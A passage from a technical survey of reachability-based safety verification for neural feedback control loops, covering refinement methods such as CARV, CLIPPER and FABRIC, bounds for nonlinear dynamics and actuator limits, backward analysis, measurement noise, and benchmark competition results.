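New noise at each step also undoes some of the benefit of small starting cells. In the one-neuron loop, even if the starting state is exactly zero and each facet uses the best slope, the lower end of the outer bound is −1.24 by the third step, while the true lower limit is −0.875. The gap appears because the noise turns the single starting state into an interval, so relaxation error accumulates again.

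### Refining only where a check fails

A loose set is acceptable if it stays clear of every unsafe region. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, use this observation in an algorithm called CARV, which computes one-step sets until one touches an unsafe region. It then recomputes that set from an earlier one, up to a maximum number of steps back, looking first for a recent set that it has already refined. If no such set gives a result that avoids the unsafe region, CARV works back to X₀ in jumps of the maximum length and recomputes a chain of tighter sets leading to the one that touched the region.

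Their main test used a robot with three state coordinates that had to avoid two circular obstacles for 52 steps. Splitting the starting set worked, but only with a grid of 6 × 6 × 18 cells, found by trial and error. This took 33,696 one-step calculations, 540 seconds and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Unrolling every step back to the start ran out of memory after 40 steps. A fixed schedule of one jump every ten steps took 9.7 seconds, but two of its sets touched an obstacle. CARV, with the same maximum jump, proved safety in 9.3 seconds. It needed no refinement until the sets reached the second obstacle, after step 35.

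CARV failed when its maximum jump was six or seven steps and succeeded with every longer maximum tested, up to 24. The fixed schedule succeeded only with jumps of eight steps. Rober and How then enlarged both obstacles, whose original radii were 2.2 and 1.6. The fixed schedule failed once they added 0.002 to each radius. The grid still succeeded with 0.11 added, and CARV with 0.20 or 0.29, depending on its maximum jump. No method that represents the sets as boxes could have succeeded with more than 0.33 added.

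Rober (2025) reports in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* that CARV also proved the safety of a six-dimensional quadrotor in 32.5 seconds, while splitting, full unrolling and a fixed schedule all failed. The robot test used a uniform grid, so a guided partition might have needed fewer cells. The tests in the 2024 paper assume that the controller reads the exact state. The algorithm can also handle noisy observations, because its one-step and longer calculations can both include noise as an input, but the sets would be larger and conflicts probably more frequent.

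### Splitting neurons and later states

Branch and bound can also split inside the unrolled graph, for example by using β-CROWN to treat a neuron as on or off at a particular step. In the one-neuron loop, two steps give four cases, which together are enough to prove the exact second set, −1 to 1.5. Twenty steps would give over a million cases. Merging the two cases into one interval after each step reduces this to 40 and, in this loop, loses no precision. With several coordinates, merging the cases into a box brings back the wrapping effect.

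*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) limits the number of cases in another way, for controllers with memory. It ranks the undecided neurons across all layers and time steps, represents the top-ranked ones exactly, and replaces the others with linear constraints. The analyst chooses how many neurons to represent exactly, which caps the complexity of the resulting sets.

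CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, can split the inputs, the neurons and the intermediate states of the unrolled graph. The inputs are the initial state and the process noise at each step, and the controller receives the exact state. Measurement noise would be another input, added to the state just before the controller receives it.

CLIPPER first computes ordinary one-step boxes, then relaxes the controller and the plant, including the plant's nonlinear terms, over the ranges those boxes give. If a box fails the safety or goal check, CLIPPER tightens it with a backward pass through the unrolled graph. If the result is still too loose, it starts splitting. To choose a split, it uses the size of the bound's gradient to estimate how strongly each state coordinate and each neuron affects the bound, so it can compare all possible splits on one scale.

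When CLIPPER cuts the range of an intermediate state in half, lines computed for one half may be invalid for trajectories that pass through the other. CLIPPER therefore restarts the one-step calculation from each new cell to find that cell's later ranges, then bounds and checks each cell separately.

Akinwande and colleagues tested these later cuts on two benchmarks, allowing 96 cells in each run. On a four-dimensional model of a wheeled vehicle, cutting intermediate states as well as the starting set reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 compared with cutting the starting set alone. On a six-dimensional model of a body controlling its orientation, the factor was 1.7. The sides of the box became about 8% shorter on average in both cases, while the computation took 25% longer for the vehicle and 15% longer for the rotating body. A gain of this size can be enough when a bound narrowly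 fails a check, but not when the bound is several times too wide.

Restarting from an intermediate set also cannot remove states that an earlier step wrongly included. In the one-neuron loop, cutting the first outer bound, −1.67 to 2, into arbitrarily small cells prevents any new error at the second step, but the lower limit stays at −1.67 because the plant leaves the false states in place. Cutting the starting set once gave a tighter lower limit of −1.63.

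### Splitting the noise

Cutting the states cannot narrow the noise, but the analyst can cut the noise directly. For the controller that levels off at 0.5, one cut at v = 0 is enough. When v is negative, both neurons are off. When v is positive, the first neuron is on, and the second neuron's lower line can have slope 1. The control is then at most y − (y − 0.5) = 0.5, and this bound is exact.

In the first step of the one-neuron loop, cutting the noise at zero raises the lower limit from −1.67 to −1.40. Cutting the state at zero instead raises it to −1.33, and making both cuts, which gives four cells, raises it to −1.25.

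Process noise enters linearly, after the network has chosen its control, so splitting the set of possible process noise doesn't improve the bound at that step. It can help only at later steps, by narrowing the states that the network observes. Splitting the set of possible measurement noise narrows the network's input immediately.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Unrolling the noisy quadrotor for 12 steps gives 150 inputs, six for the initial state and 12 noise inputs per step, so halving every input would produce 2¹⁵⁰ cells, about 10⁴⁵. Halving only the six sensor errors and merging the results into one box after each step gives 64 cells per step, or 768 one-step calculations in total. That number is manageable, but each merged box again discards the links between coordinates that unrolling would have preserved. A practical search would split only the few noise inputs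 that most affect the facet in question, such as the error in the distance reading when the braking car is close to the obstacle.

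## Nonlinear dynamics and actuator limits

The facet calculation assumes that the plant is linear and that the actuator can deliver any control the network outputs. Real brakes and motors have limits, and many vehicles turn, swing or meet air resistance in ways that linear equations don't describe. The analyst can build a control limit into the network, but must bound nonlinear dynamics separately.

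### Control limits as two extra layers

Suppose the actuator accepts only controls between u_min and u_max. If the network requests p, the plant receives min(u_max, max(u_min, p)). Hu and colleagues reproduce this clipping exactly with two ReLUs. The first raises requests that are too low, and the second lowers those that are too high:

q = u_min + ReLU(p − u_min)

u = u_max − ReLU(u_max − q)

Everett and colleagues absorb the constants into the biases of the neighbouring layers. This gives an ordinary network with two more ReLU layers, so the earlier derivation applies unchanged. Clipping the bounding lines directly would be less convenient, because a clipped line bends upwards at one limit and downwards at the other, and maximising it over the states is no longer a linear program.

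The extra layers are exact for any single observation, but a linear relaxation has to enclose each new ReLU between two lines. Let the limits be −1 and 1, and let p lie between −2 and 2. The first ReLU's upper line gives q ≤ 0.75p + 0.5. If the second ReLU's lower line has slope k, then

u ≤ 1 − 0.5k + 0.75kp.

With k = 1, the bound is 0.75p + 0.5, which equals 1.25 at p = 1 and exceeds the limit. A single line bounding the whole clipping function from above, (2p + 1)/3, would equal 1 there. The first bound is 0.25 higher because the second line is computed from the first ReLU's loose upper line instead of its true output.

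With k = 0, the bound is u ≤ 1. Everett and colleagues recommend zero slopes for the lower lines of both added ReLUs, so that the bounds never exceed the actuator's limits. But a flat bound ignores how the control depends on the state. Consider a plant whose next state is x + u, with x between −2 and 2 and a network that outputs p = −x. The true next state lies between −1 and 1. With k = 1, the upper bound on the next state is 0.25x + 0.5, whose maximum is 1, the exact limit. With k = 0, the upper bound is x + 1, whose maximum is 3. Both bounds are sound, so an analyst can compute both and keep the smaller.

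Measurement noise also affects the choice of line. If the network outputs 1.8 and the actuator limit is 1, an error that shifts the output by 0.5 has no effect on the plant, because the actuator stays at its limit. The value given by the line with slope 0.75 still changes by three quarters of that shift, while the value given by the flat line doesn't change.

### Where the facet derivation breaks down

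For a linear plant, the sign of each entry of aB determines whether the upper or lower line gives the worst control. For a nonlinear plant, that sign may change with the state. In a standard benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the control's effect on the pole's angular velocity is proportional to the cosine of the pole's angle. The same push therefore has opposite effects when the pole is above and below horizontal, so if the current set includes states of both kinds, neither line gives the worst control for all of them.

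With nonlinear dynamics, the maximum over a box of states may also lie away from the corners. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, but x(1 − x) is zero at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 and peaks in the middle. Finally, it may not be possible to maximise over the noise separately from the state. A sensor error changes the cart's control, and the cosine of the angle scales that change, so the worst error depends on the state.

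A change of variables sometimes avoids these problems. The quadrotor model of Everett and colleagues is linear because its controls are the tangents of pitch and roll instead of the angles. Otherwise, the analyst has to enclose the nonlinear terms, not just approximate them closely, because, as *OVERT* explains, finding no counterexample in an approximate model doesn't rule one out in the original system.

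### Bounding a squared speed by hand

Air resistance grows with the square of the speed s. Suppose s lies between 9 and 11 metres per second. The graph of s² bends upwards, so the chord between its end points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. The chord joins (9, 81) to (11, 121), and the tangent at s = 10 is parallel to it:

20s − 100 ≤ s² ≤ 20s − 99.

These lines are only 1 apart, while the range of s² alone, from 81 to 121, is 40 wide. The chord's greatest distance from the curve is a quarter of the square of the interval's width, so using two chords that meet at s = 10 reduces this distance from 1 to 0.25.

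Let air resistance remove 0.001s² from the braking car's speed s at each step (an exaggerated amount). The highest next speed occurs when the resistance is weakest, so the analyst uses the tangent. At 11 metres per second, the tangent gives a reduction of 0.120, while the true reduction is 0.121. The upper limit on the next speed falls from 10.955 to 10.835 metres per second, just above the true maximum of 10.834. The sensor error still contributes 0.041 because the resistance depends on the true speed, not the reading.

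### Semidefinite relaxation of polynomials

Everett and colleagues add a polynomial f̄(x) to the linear plant:

x(t+1) = A x + f̄(x) + B u + c + w.

The control still enters linearly, so the choice of lines and the noise terms stay the same. Only the expression maximised over states changes, from m x to m x + a f̄(x). Maximising the new expression is NP-hard in general.

To fix this, they first introduce new variables until every term is at most quadratic. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ becomes s₁s₂, with s₁ = x₁x₂ and s₂ = x₃x₄. A matrix S then represents all the pairwise products of the variables and the constant 1. S has rank one for any real state, but requiring this makes the problem non-convex. Dropping the rank condition and keeping S ⪰ 0 gives a semidefinite program whose maximum is at least the true maximum.

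For the squared speed, let q stand for s². The matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, q) is positive semidefinite exactly when q ≥ s². Requiring (s − 9)(11 − s) ≥ 0 and replacing s² with q also gives q ≤ 20s − 99. The relaxation therefore bounds q above by the same chord, but below by the curve itself. Higher-degree polynomials need more variables, which the relaxation may link only loosely.

The published test uses a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, its equations are

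ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.6x₂ − x₁³ + u

where the dot means the rate of change. Everett and colleagues used steps of 0.3 seconds and bounded six of them. The bounds contained all the simulated states, but were looser than those for linear plants. As in the linear method, only a box or polytope passes from one step to the next. The test had no noise, but measurement noise would contribute the same term as before, a B Y v.

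### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model carries a polynomial and an error interval from step to step. Write the speed as s = 10 + z, with z between −1 and 1. Then s² = 100 + 20z + z². A first-order Taylor model keeps 100 + 20z and puts z² into an error interval from 0 to 1, which reproduces the chord and tangent above. A second-order model keeps all three terms, so it needs no error interval. Later states are polynomials in the same z, so the model preserves their dependence on the starting state. But repeated multiplication raises the polynomial's degree, so the software eventually has to move the higher-degree terms into the error interval.

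Two current tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines these models symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds on the network, while JuliaReach analyses the network with zonotopes. To include measurement noise, an analyst could add a new variable for the error in each reading at each step, just before the network. Putting the error in the Taylor model's remainder interval instead would keep the polynomial smaller but lose track of how the same error affects different coordinates.

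CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope, c + Gξ, is linear in the entries of ξ. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of these entries, so it can have curved, non-convex shapes. For example, the points (10 + ξ, 100 + 20ξ + ξ²) trace the graph of s² exactly. An ordinary zonotope containing this curve would also have to include the points between the curve and its chord.

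CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to enclose the network's outputs layer by layer, and encloses the plant's equations with linear or polynomial approximations plus an error. The resulting set becomes the starting set for the next step. Each noisy reading would add another entry to ξ before the first layer. Over many steps, the set would accumulate terms, and CORA would have to simplify it, making the bounds somewhat more conservative.

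### Inclusion functions and mixed monotonicity

An inclusion function takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains every possible output. For s², it maps the interval from 9 to 11 to the interval from 81 to 121. *immrax* (2024), which introduces a software toolbox of the same name, builds inclusion functions for complicated expressions by composing those of simpler ones. This is fast, but it can treat each occurrence of a repeated variable as independent. For s − 0.001s² on the same interval, the simplest calculation subtracts the smallest reduction, 0.081, from the highest speed, 11, and gives an upper limit of 10.919, whereas the true maximum is 10.879.

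Mixed monotonicity, as *TIRA* (2019) describes it, separates a function into increasing and decreasing parts. To find an upper limit, the analyst uses the upper end of each variable in the increasing part and the lower end in the decreasing part. Separating s from −0.001s² again gives an upper limit of 10.919. But the whole expression is increasing throughout this range, since its derivative, 1 − 0.002s, is positive. Its values at 9 and 11 are therefore the exact limits, 8.919 and 10.879. More generally, *TIRA* gives the tightest possible box when the whole system is monotone.

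immrax computes lower and upper bounds on a plant's n state coordinates by simulating a single trajectory of a system with 2n coordinates. These bounds form a box, although a newer version can propagate a polytope instead by linearising the plant around a central trajectory. Both versions use CROWN to bound the network. Measurement noise would widen the box of inputs that CROWN receives.

### Piecewise-linear enclosures

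*OVERT* rewrites the plant's equations as sums and functions of one variable, then bounds each curved function with several chords and tangents. It places the joints to minimise the area between the bounds and the curve. It handles products, such as speed times the cosine of the heading in a simple car model, by shifting and scaling both factors to make them positive and then using the identity xy = exp(log x + log y).

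Because every piece is linear, one mixed-integer program can describe both the plant and a ReLU network. Measurement noise would add bounded variables v to this program, and the network's input would be y = Cᵀx + v. OvertPoly, the method in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, handles terms with several variables more directly, computing upper and lower values on a grid and interpolating linearly between the grid points. Both methods can either carry a box from one step to the next or keep the equations of several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* uses the box version.

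CLIPPER replaces each piecewise enclosure with one linear function above and one below, so that CROWN's backward pass can include the plant. An upper function of any slope is sound if its constant term is large enough to keep it on or above the enclosure at every grid point. For s² with grid points 9, 10 and 11, an upper line of slope 20 needs a constant of at least 81 − 180 = −99, 100 − 200 = −100 and 121 − 220 = −99. The largest is −99, which gives the chord again. CLIPPER can tune these slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for neurons. By default it passes a box from each step to the next, and it unrolls several steps when a box fails a check. Measurement noise would be one more input at each step.

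Akinwande and colleagues compared these direct enclosures with bounds that first split each term into simpler functions. On the car model, splitting the terms gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume after 15 steps, but took seven times as long.

### What Euler steps leave unproved

Physical systems move continuously, while a sampled model gives the state only at separate instants. The usual way to obtain such a model is Euler's rule,

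x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k), u(k)) Δt,

which assumes that the rate of change stays the same throughout the step. A proof about this model leaves two gaps. The real system may be in a different state at the next sampling instant, and it may enter an unsafe region between instants.

The braking car's distance equation uses the speed at the start of each 0.05-second step. If the car decelerates at 4.5 metres per second squared, it travels 0.0056 metres less per step than the model predicts, or about 11 centimetres less over 20 steps. Overestimating the distance is safe here, but the same equation would underestimate it for an accelerating car, which would be dangerous.

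An analyst can treat the error at the sampling instants as process noise. If the deceleration always lies between 0 and 9 metres per second squared, the true next distance exceeds Euler's value by between 0 and 0.011 metres, and the limits on w can include this range. A linear plant with constant control during each step has exact sampled equations, so Euler's rule is unnecessary. In both cases, the states between samples need a separate bound. Continuous-time tools typically find a box that contains the state throughout the step, then use it to bound the error of a Taylor expansion in time.

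Large time steps can reverse a safety result. In the TORA benchmark, a rotating weight steadies a cart attached to a wall by a spring. The network acts once per second, and the cart's position must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Three tools have proved that it does in continuous time. Without the weight's small influence, the cart would oscillate with constant amplitude, but in an Euler model with one-second steps, the amplitude would grow by a factor of √2 at each step. From every allowed start, the Euler model puts the cart between about −2.9 and −2.4 at the third step. The control cannot prevent this because it first affects the cart's position at the fourth step.

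Akinwande and colleagues say they used this one-second Euler step, yet they list five tools as certifying the benchmark. That result cannot hold for the model as printed, so the experiments may have used a finer step or a different check.

Whether the single-pendulum benchmark meets its specification also depends on the model. Three tools proved that it does when the plant is continuous and the network updates its control every 0.05 seconds. The specification fails in the Euler version and when the network responds continuously.

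### Results on standard benchmarks

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Some benchmarks have several instances, with different controllers or starting conditions, and only CORA has results for all of them.

| Tool | Main representation of the plant's states | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
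|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Boxes or polytopes | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The immrax row lists the attitude-control result as proved, as in the report's text, although the report's table marks it as disproved. All of immrax's results assume that the network responds continuously.

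Some of the proofs cover less than the original benchmark. CORA verified the cart-pole benchmark only after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40% of its length. An aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark allows several pilot responses to each warning, but the tools modeled only pilots who always chose the middle response or always chose the one that seemed worst. JuliaReach treated the process noise in the car model as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover noise that changes during the run.

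For a drone with 12 state coordinates, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches and holds its target altitude. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and 1,024 cells, and JuliaReach succeeded only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six coordinates. None of the tools solved the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, even though its plant is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance.

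Training a controller on sets of states can make it easier to verify. For a robot navigating around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained this way. The competition's networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on Euler-discretized versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They report that CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7, while OvertPoly, OVERT's verifier and CROWN-Reach solved 4 each. However, the specifications of 4 instances fail, and computing reachable sets for those instances counts as solving them. CLIPPER has only 6 listed proofs, CORA 5 and immrax 3.

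CORA had the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER's boxes fit poorly when a vehicle's changing heading rotates the set. CORA was also faster on the car and navigation benchmarks, but on adaptive cruise control CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60.4. These results don't carry over directly to continuous time. CROWN-Reach had no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code, and CORA failed on the Euler version of the drone, although it had handled the drone in the 2026 competition.

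In both sets of tests, every controller receives the exact state, with no measurement noise. The only explicit noise is a process disturbance of at most 0.0001 in the car model's acceleration. The results are therefore weak evidence of how tight these methods' bounds would be with noisy sensors. In CLIPPER's first pass over the car model, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were undecided, and it never split a neuron in any of the tests because most of the error came from the plant. Noisy readings would widen the network's input range and could leave many more neurons undecided.

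## Checking a safety specification

A reach-avoid specification requires the system to end in a goal set and never enter an avoid set. Everett and colleagues use a goal set G and a sequence of avoid sets A(0), …, A(N), one for each step, so an obstacle can move or a limit can take effect at a later step. The outer bounds R̄(0), …, R̄(N) prove that the system meets the specification if R̄(N) lies entirely inside G and R̄(t) shares no state with A(t) at any step t from 0 to N.

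Akinwande and colleagues allow the system to reach the goal at any step up to N. Their test requires a single step at which the whole outer bound on the reachable set lies in the goal. Such a step may not exist even if every trajectory visits the goal, because some trajectories may already have left when others arrive. If the analyst splits the starting set into cells, the test can use a different step for each cell.

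### The tests as linear programs

Suppose the outer bound is the polytope A_out x ≤ b_out and the goal consists of the inequalities gᵢ x ≤ hᵢ. For each of these inequalities, a linear program finds the worst state in the outer bound:

maximise gᵢ x subject to A_out x ≤ b_out.

The goal test passes if every maximum is at most hᵢ.

For an avoid set E x ≤ f, the solver looks for a state that satisfies A_out x ≤ b_out and E x ≤ f together. If no such state exists, there are non-negative row vectors λ and μ with

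λ A_out + μ E = 0 and λ b_out + μ f < 0.

Multiplying the inequalities by these weights and adding them gives the contradiction that zero is at most a negative number. Anyone can check the weights without repeating the search.

If an avoid set isn't convex, we can cut it into polytopes and test each one. For example, the region outside a corridor is a union of half-planes, one beyond each wall. A goal made of several pieces is harder to check, because an outer bound can lie across two pieces without fitting inside either.

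For boxes, both tests only compare the limits of each coordinate. But a box can fail a test that a polytope with a well-chosen facet would pass. Suppose the braking car's distance d from the obstacle must always exceed the distance it would travel in two seconds at its current speed s, so the avoid set is d − 2s ≤ 0. A box includes the point with the shortest distance and the highest speed, even if no reachable state has both. A facet with normal (−1, 2) bounds 2s − d directly.

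### What a pass or a failure means

For any starting state in X₀ and any noise within the limits, the resulting state x(t) belongs to the reachable set R(t), which lies inside R̄(t). If R̄(t) does not intersect A(t), then x(t) is outside A(t). If R̄(N) lies inside G, then x(N) is in G. Since the starting state and noise are arbitrary, every trajectory of the modelled system meets the specification when both conditions hold. The argument holds however loose the outer bounds are, provided they contain the reachable sets.

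A failed test means that the outer bound and the avoid set overlap. This does not prove the system unsafe, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states they share.

In the one-neuron loop with measurement errors of up to ±1, let the avoid set be x ≤ −2. After two steps the true set runs from −1 to 1.5, so the system is safe. The unsplit outer bound runs from about −2.20 to 1.5 and overlaps the avoid set, so it fails to prove safety. Splitting the starting interval at zero gives lower limits of −1.33 after one step and −1.63 after two, and the avoid test passes. In the weighted form, adding −x ≤ 1.63 to x ≤ −2 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.37. The same addition for the unsplit bound gives 0 ≤ 0.20, which is not a contradiction.

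### Verified, falsified or inconclusive

An analysis verifies the system if the outer bounds pass the tests, and falsifies it if a concrete trajectory breaks the specification. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the state of the one-neuron loop must stay below 1.9 from the first step onwards. If the state starts at 3 and the observation error is −1, the next state is 2, which violates the requirement. Without noise the next state never exceeds 1.5, so a simulation with perfect readings would miss the violation.

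An analyst can use a failed bound to choose a trajectory to simulate. In the recursive analysis, the lowest second state comes from x = −1.67 with an error of 1, but no starting state leads to −1.67, so simulating from there proves nothing. An unrolled bound is more useful because its worst case consists of a starting state and a full sequence of errors. Here, the worst case starts at −1 and has two errors of 1. When the analyst simulates it with the real network, the state stays at −1 for both steps, so the violation isn't real and the analyst has to refine the bound.

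When a cell's bound fails to prove the specification, CLIPPER looks for a real counterexample and splits the cell only if it finds none. Akinwande and colleagues also ran one random sampler with a fixed budget on every benchmark problem to find false specifications. A trajectory refutes a reach requirement only if it is outside the goal at every permitted step. Simulating first makes sense because finding a violation in seconds saves hours of refinement.

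### Working backwards

Backward analysis starts from the avoid set or the goal and computes the states that lead there. It can't simply run the network in reverse, because a ReLU output of zero could come from any negative input and a layer's weight matrix may have no inverse.

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, therefore use only forward bounds on the network. For each step back from a target set, they do the following:

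1. Ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted control leads to the target.
2. Compute the network's bounding lines over this box.
3. Find a smaller box containing every state from which some control between the lines leads to the target.

For a linear plant, each side of a box comes from solving a linear program. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) introduced this approach. The later work adds better ways to split the boxes and a mixed-integer version for nonlinear plants.

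The result is an outer set, which suits an avoid test because it contains every dangerous state, though it may also contain harmless ones. The system is therefore safe if the starting set does not overlap the avoid set or any of its outer backward sets. A goal test needs an inner set, which contains only states that reach the goal. Everett and colleagues compute an inner set by requiring every control between the bounding lines, not just one, to lead to the target.

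### What noise changes

Everett and colleagues derive their backward sets assuming perfect observations and no noise, and Rober and colleagues also assume the controller reads the exact state. With noise, the same state can lead to several next states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* therefore distinguishes states that may reach a target (under at least one disturbance sequence) from states that must reach it (under every sequence). Checking that the system avoids a target requires an outer bound on the "may" set, and checking that it reaches a goal requires an inner bound on the "must" set.

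Suppose the state of the one-neuron loop must be between −1 and 1 after one step. With perfect readings, every starting state from −1 to 2 meets this requirement. With reading errors of up to ±1, starting states from −1 to 3 may meet it, but only those from −1 to 1 are guaranteed to. Applying the noise-free result to the noisy loop would be unsound because, from a state of 2, an error of −1 gives a reading of 1 and a next state of 1.5, outside the required range.

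The forward derivation also provides the bound used to compute the inner set. For a target facet with normal a and limit h, it gives a x(t+1) ≤ m x + n, where n includes the worst errors. Any state in the region covered by the lines must reach the target if m x + n ≤ h for every facet. With the lines computed for starts between −1 and 3, this condition certifies only the states from 0 to 1, half of the exact "must" set, because the upper line overestimates the control for negative states.

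For the outer set, v and w become extra variables in the third step's linear programs, with their limits as constraints. The solver can then use whichever errors make the target easiest to reach. In both cases, the lines must cover the full range of noisy observations.

For process noise, shrinking the target simplifies the check. If the noise can move the state by up to 0.1 either way, any state whose noise-free successor lies between −0.9 and 0.9 is guaranteed to reach the interval from −1 to 1. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses backward sets shrunk in this way to guide a controller's training. Shrinking the target by a fixed amount doesn't work as well for measurement noise, because the effect of that noise depends on how steeply the controller's output changes at each state.

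*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer sets together for networks with polynomial activation functions. It bounds each output between two linear functions. A state belongs to the inner set if the upper function satisfies all of the target's inequalities, and the algorithm discards the state if the lower function violates any of them. It then splits the undecided regions where it estimates that splitting will most reduce the gap between the functions. The formulation has no noise, so the two sets differ only because of approximation.

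### Robots that can pass on either side

Rober and colleagues trained a network to steer a robot around a square obstacle two units wide. The robot started in a small square five units to the left and passed above or below the obstacle depending on its starting position. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis was inconclusive. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and did not overlap the starting square, which proved safety. They took 2.0 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward sets.

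Splitting the starting square could also have helped the forward analysis, but only if the split followed the boundary the controller had learned between the two routes. Rober and colleagues also trained a deliberately faulty controller that steered the system into the obstacle from some states. Its backward sets grew until they included the starting square, so the method did not certify the controller.

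In a nonlinear version, the network chose a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π. The robot was safe when it began in its starting area, but the backward sets stretched far to the right of the obstacle, away from the start, because of how the network represented angles. The correct heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. These are almost the same direction, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output had to pass through π somewhere between them, which sent the robot straight back into the obstacle. If the headings had run from −π to π, the flaw would have been on the left, where the robot started.

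Another test used a linear quadrotor model with six state coordinates. A uniform grid needed 15,625 cells per step to prove safety, and the original version of the method took 3,796 seconds. Guided splitting and faster handling of the linear programs reduced this to 28 seconds. The avoid set in this test includes only states where the position is inside the obstacle and each velocity coordinate is between −1 and 1. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a quadrotor passing through the obstacle at a higher speed.

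### Combining forward and backward analysis

FABRIC, published in March 2026, divides a run of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the goal or avoid set. For a goal, the forward outer bound at step F must lie inside the inner "must" set for B steps. For an avoid set, the forward bounds up to step F must not overlap it, and the bound at step F must also not overlap the outer "may" sets for up to B steps. Every trajectory is in the forward set at step F, so these conditions cover the whole run.

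FABRIC first computes its outer sets over the whole operating region, so the first approximation is loose. It then uses each result as a smaller region for the next round. In the noisy one-neuron loop, for example, the operating region runs from −4 to 4 and the avoid set is x ≤ −2. In the first round, the upper line is ½(y + 5), and every state up to −0.67 seems able to reach the avoid set in one step. Recomputing the line over this smaller region lowers the limit to −1.87. In the third round, the neuron is always off, so the state doesn't change and the limit is exactly −2.

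This result shows that the earlier two-step example is safe, without splitting the starting set. The first forward bound runs from −1.67 to 2 and does not overlap the avoid set or the set of states that may enter it one step later.

The algorithm computes inner sets by combining sampling with proof. Its most successful variant samples points in the outer set and keeps those whose forward bounds lie in the target. It fits a large box inside the convex hull of these points, then uses a forward analysis of the whole box to try to prove that every point in it leads into the target.

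On a six-dimensional attitude-control model, FABRIC took less time than the earlier mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues, and its outer sets had less than 1/2,900 of the volume, which corresponds to sides about 3.8 times shorter. The earlier method often ran out of time on the harder models, which loosened its sets. BURNS, an earlier tool for computing inner sets, found larger ones than FABRIC on the simple TORA benchmark but did not certify them with a forward check. It found no usable set on the two harder models.

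The combined strategy had mixed results. Forward analysis checks the goal and avoid requirements in one run, whereas FABRIC needs two. The table gives the total times for the largest controllers.

| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone (seconds) | FABRIC, both requirements (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 2,928 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 14,841 |

On the wheeled vehicle, FABRIC replaced only the last three of 50 forward steps. Mixed-integer programs can become much harder with each unrolled step, so removing a few may save a lot of time. On attitude control, FABRIC was 1.7 times faster for the avoid requirement but slower for the goal, because it had to check the inner set repeatedly. The analyst has to choose F and B in advance, and FABRIC has no automatic way to choose them.

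FABRIC's model includes process noise, but its controller reads the exact state. Measurement noise would enlarge the "may" sets and shrink the "must" sets, so these times may not be a good guide for systems with noisy sensors.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies to a model of the plant. An analyst can include modelling errors as process noise, but only if their size has a known limit. Such a limit is harder to establish for a learned model. Albool and Shoukry's largest control example is a network that approximates a linearised simulation of a running robot. Their guarantees apply to this network, and they tested its agreement with the original simulator only by experiment. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, a small recurrent network models two carts joined by springs and dampers. The analysis finds all the starting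 states from which this network can reach an unsafe region in five steps, but the real carts may behave differently.

The guarantee also requires the noise to stay within its limits. In the one-neuron loop, a single error of 3 instead of 1 moves the state from −1 to −2, which is in the avoid set. Searching for the smallest harmful error shows how much noise the system can tolerate. If the observations come from a camera, the guarantee also depends on how accurately a model reproduces the images.

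A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants. The ground robot can move up to one unit along each axis per step, and its obstacle extends one unit from the origin in each direction. A robot that moves in a straight line from (−1.1, 0.6) to (−0.6, 1.1) is outside the obstacle at both instants but cuts across its corner in between. If the velocity is constant during each step, proving that the sampled positions avoid an obstacle enlarged by half a unit on every side also rules out collisions between samples, because the robot is always within half a unit of a sampled position along each axis.

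Numerical error is another risk, because linear-program solvers commonly accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶. FABRIC uses the solver's certified bound on each optimum rather than the best solution found so far. This keeps the sets sound if the solver stops early, but it doesn't remove rounding errors. A stricter implementation would round every bound outwards. It could also check the weights λ and μ in exact arithmetic, although this covers only the final test, not the calculation of the outer bounds. The network on the real controller also rounds its results, and the analyst can treat the resulting difference as a small extra error in the control.

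### Beyond the last step

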